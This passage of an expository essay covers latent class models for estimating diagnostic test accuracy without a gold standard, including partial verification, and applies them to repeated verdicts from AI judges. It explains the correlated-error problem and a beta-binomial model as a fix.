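Pepe and Janes also object that the disease in a latent class model has no clinical definition, so it is unclear what condition the estimated "sensitivity" refers to. The model's two groups may differ in some way other than the disease. In the hearing data, a simple rule based on the model calls a subject impaired if at least two tests are positive. This rule misclassified 42% of the unimpaired subjects and 30% of the impaired ones.

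In *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang respond to part of this objection by adding a layer of hidden variables to the model. Tests based on different biological phenomena measure different hidden variables, each of which is an imperfect sign of the disease. For chlamydia, one such variable might be whether the specimen contains the bacterium's DNA. Two DNA-based tests could then agree perfectly about the DNA and both be wrong about the infection. The extra layer makes the assumptions more realistic, but researchers still need outside knowledge to decide which tests measure the same hidden variable.

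In 2005, Pepe and Janes cautioned strongly against latent class analysis with only three tests and said that one could not endorse its results as scientific. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), is more moderate and concludes that researchers must carefully justify their assumptions about dependence, using a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results. I think the later position is better because a model with well-supported assumptions can be useful. But the hearing data show how badly the model can fail when researchers assume independence only because the calculation requires it.

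### Verifying a small share of the cases

Knowing the true status of a few cases can show that the independence model is wrong when the test results alone can't. In population 2, both tests are negative on 5,155 specimens, of which 500 (9.7%) are infected. The fitted independence model predicts only 2.1%. If the laboratory ran a perfect test on 100 of these specimens chosen at random, it would find about ten infections on average, while the model predicts two. Ten infections in 100 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%, which excludes the model's prediction.

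Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, developed models that combine cases verified by the gold standard with unverified cases. They found that choosing between dependence models is easier when some cases are verified, whether researchers select them at random or according to their test results. A summary on the National Institutes of Health website, *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, says that verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

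This requires a gold standard that researchers can apply to at least some patients. If they have one, they could also estimate accuracy from the weighted sample described earlier, without a latent class model. But the model also uses the results of the unverified patients, which can make its estimates more precise.

### Ten verdicts from one AI judge

Zhang and Martinez also used the 52,500 verdicts described in the previous section to test the independence assumption. They calculated how many independent verdicts would be equivalent to a judge's ten verdicts on an answer. This effective number depends on the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer and is given by the formula Kohli used for panels.

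Zhang and Martinez calculated the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge wouldn't appear inconsistent or repetitive just because it could tell the two apart. In the easier set, where half the answers were correct, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Collecting more verdicts would hardly help, because the number of independent verdicts they're worth can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With the standard prompt, twenty verdicts from the least correlated judge would be worth 1.89 independent ones, up from 1.81 for ten, and no number of verdicts from that judge would be worth 2.

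Larger judges weren't clearly more or less correlated than smaller ones. Differences in difficulty between answers might explain the correlation, so with one prompt the judges also rated how hard each answer was to check. These ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation, and usually less than 15%. The judges rated almost everything as easy, and one put all 250 answers in the lowest two of five difficulty levels.

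Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that assumes independent verdicts and compared its estimates with the human labels. The model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes, excluded the value calculated from those labels in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set. The model also underestimated the judge's total error rate in every combination, by a median of 31 percentage points.

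If a model assumes that a judge's repeated verdicts are independent, a judge that repeats its mistakes more consistently appears more accurate. Suppose a judge evaluates 100 incorrect answers ten times each, and always passes the same 15 and rejects the other 85. Its false acceptance rate is 15%, but if the verdicts were independent, the probability that an incorrect answer would pass all ten times would be 0.15¹⁰, or about 6 in a billion. The model therefore classifies the 15 answers as correct and estimates a false acceptance rate close to zero.

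### The beta-binomial repair

Zhang and Martinez's proposed fix gives each answer its own probability of passing. For incorrect answers, these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, with the false acceptance rate as its mean. For correct answers, the mean is the judge's sensitivity. One extra parameter, the correlation, determines how widely the probabilities vary around the mean. With a false acceptance rate of 15% and a correlation of 0.8, about 9% of incorrect answers would pass all ten times, so the model can fit such answers without counting them as correct.

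The method needs five verdicts per answer instead of three because of the extra parameter. The data are the numbers of answers that passed zero times, once, twice and so on. With four verdicts, these counts give four equations for four unknowns: the share of correct answers, the two error rates and the correlation. But the equations can have two solutions. In an example from Zhang and Martinez, half the answers are correct, the false acceptance rate is 15% and the correlation is 0.5. The same counts would arise if a quarter of the answers were correct, the false acceptance rate was 38% and the correlation was 0.71. Five verdicts rule out a second solution for almost all values of the unknowns.

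On the easier set, the new model's 95% intervals contained the human-label value 90% of the time for both the share of correct answers and the false acceptance rate. But the intervals for the false acceptance rate averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the independence model. An evaluator would learn little about the rate from a 53-point interval. On the harder set, the intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the human-label value only 57% of the time, mainly because of the seven combinations in which the judge's J was zero or negative.

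Their simulations show a further limit. The judge's true total error rate was 25 points, and each of 250 answers received ten verdicts:

| Correlation between verdicts | Error of independence model | Error of beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 points too low | 0.2 points too low |
| 0.25 | 2.1 points too low | 0.4 points too high |
| 0.5 | 8.7 points too low | 1.6 points too low |
| 0.75 | 16.8 points too low | 10.0 points too low |
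| 0.9 | 21.7 points too low | 18.7 points too low |

The repair works well up to a correlation of about 0.5, but with the standard prompt on the easier set, six of the seven real judges had correlations above 0.7. At a correlation of 1, all ten verdicts on an answer are the same, so the data cannot separate the error rates from the share of correct answers.

Human labels help here, as verification does in medicine. In another simulation, with 500 answers and a correlation of 0.5, Zhang and Martinez revealed whether each of 50 randomly chosen answers was correct. Using those 50 labels alone, the typical error in the estimated share of correct answers was 6.8 points. Adding a judge with a J of 0.75 reduced it to 3.7 points with the beta-binomial model and 4.8 points with prediction-powered inference. With a judge whose J was 0.2, the beta-binomial model did no better than the labels alone,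 and prediction-powered inference did worse. The comparison favored the beta-binomial model because the simulated data followed its assumptions exactly.

### Asking again and asking another model

Repeated verdicts from one judge can share errors, and so can verdicts from different judges, but the two cases need different treatment. Asking the same judge again can reveal only random variation, like running the same PCR test twice on one swab. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez, taking the majority of ten verdicts raised the share of correctly classified answers from 86% to almost 100% when the verdicts were independent. When the correlation between verdicts was 0.9, taking the majority made practically no difference.

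A different model may avoid a mistake that the first judge always makes, but the benefit can still be small. Kohli found that nine models were worth about two independent judges. That figure isn't directly comparable with the results for repeated verdicts, because the tasks and models differed.

The beta-binomial model would need changes before it could be applied to a panel of different judges. It assumes that all verdicts have the same error rates and that every pair of verdicts is equally correlated. Different judges have different error rates, and some pairs share more mistakes than others. An evaluator would need to include covariances for particular pairs, which brings back the problem of deciding which pairs to include.

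When an evaluator has a weak judge and wants to know a model's accuracy, Zhang and Martinez advise collecting more human labels instead of more verdicts from the judge. Deciding which individual answers are correct requires a better judge.
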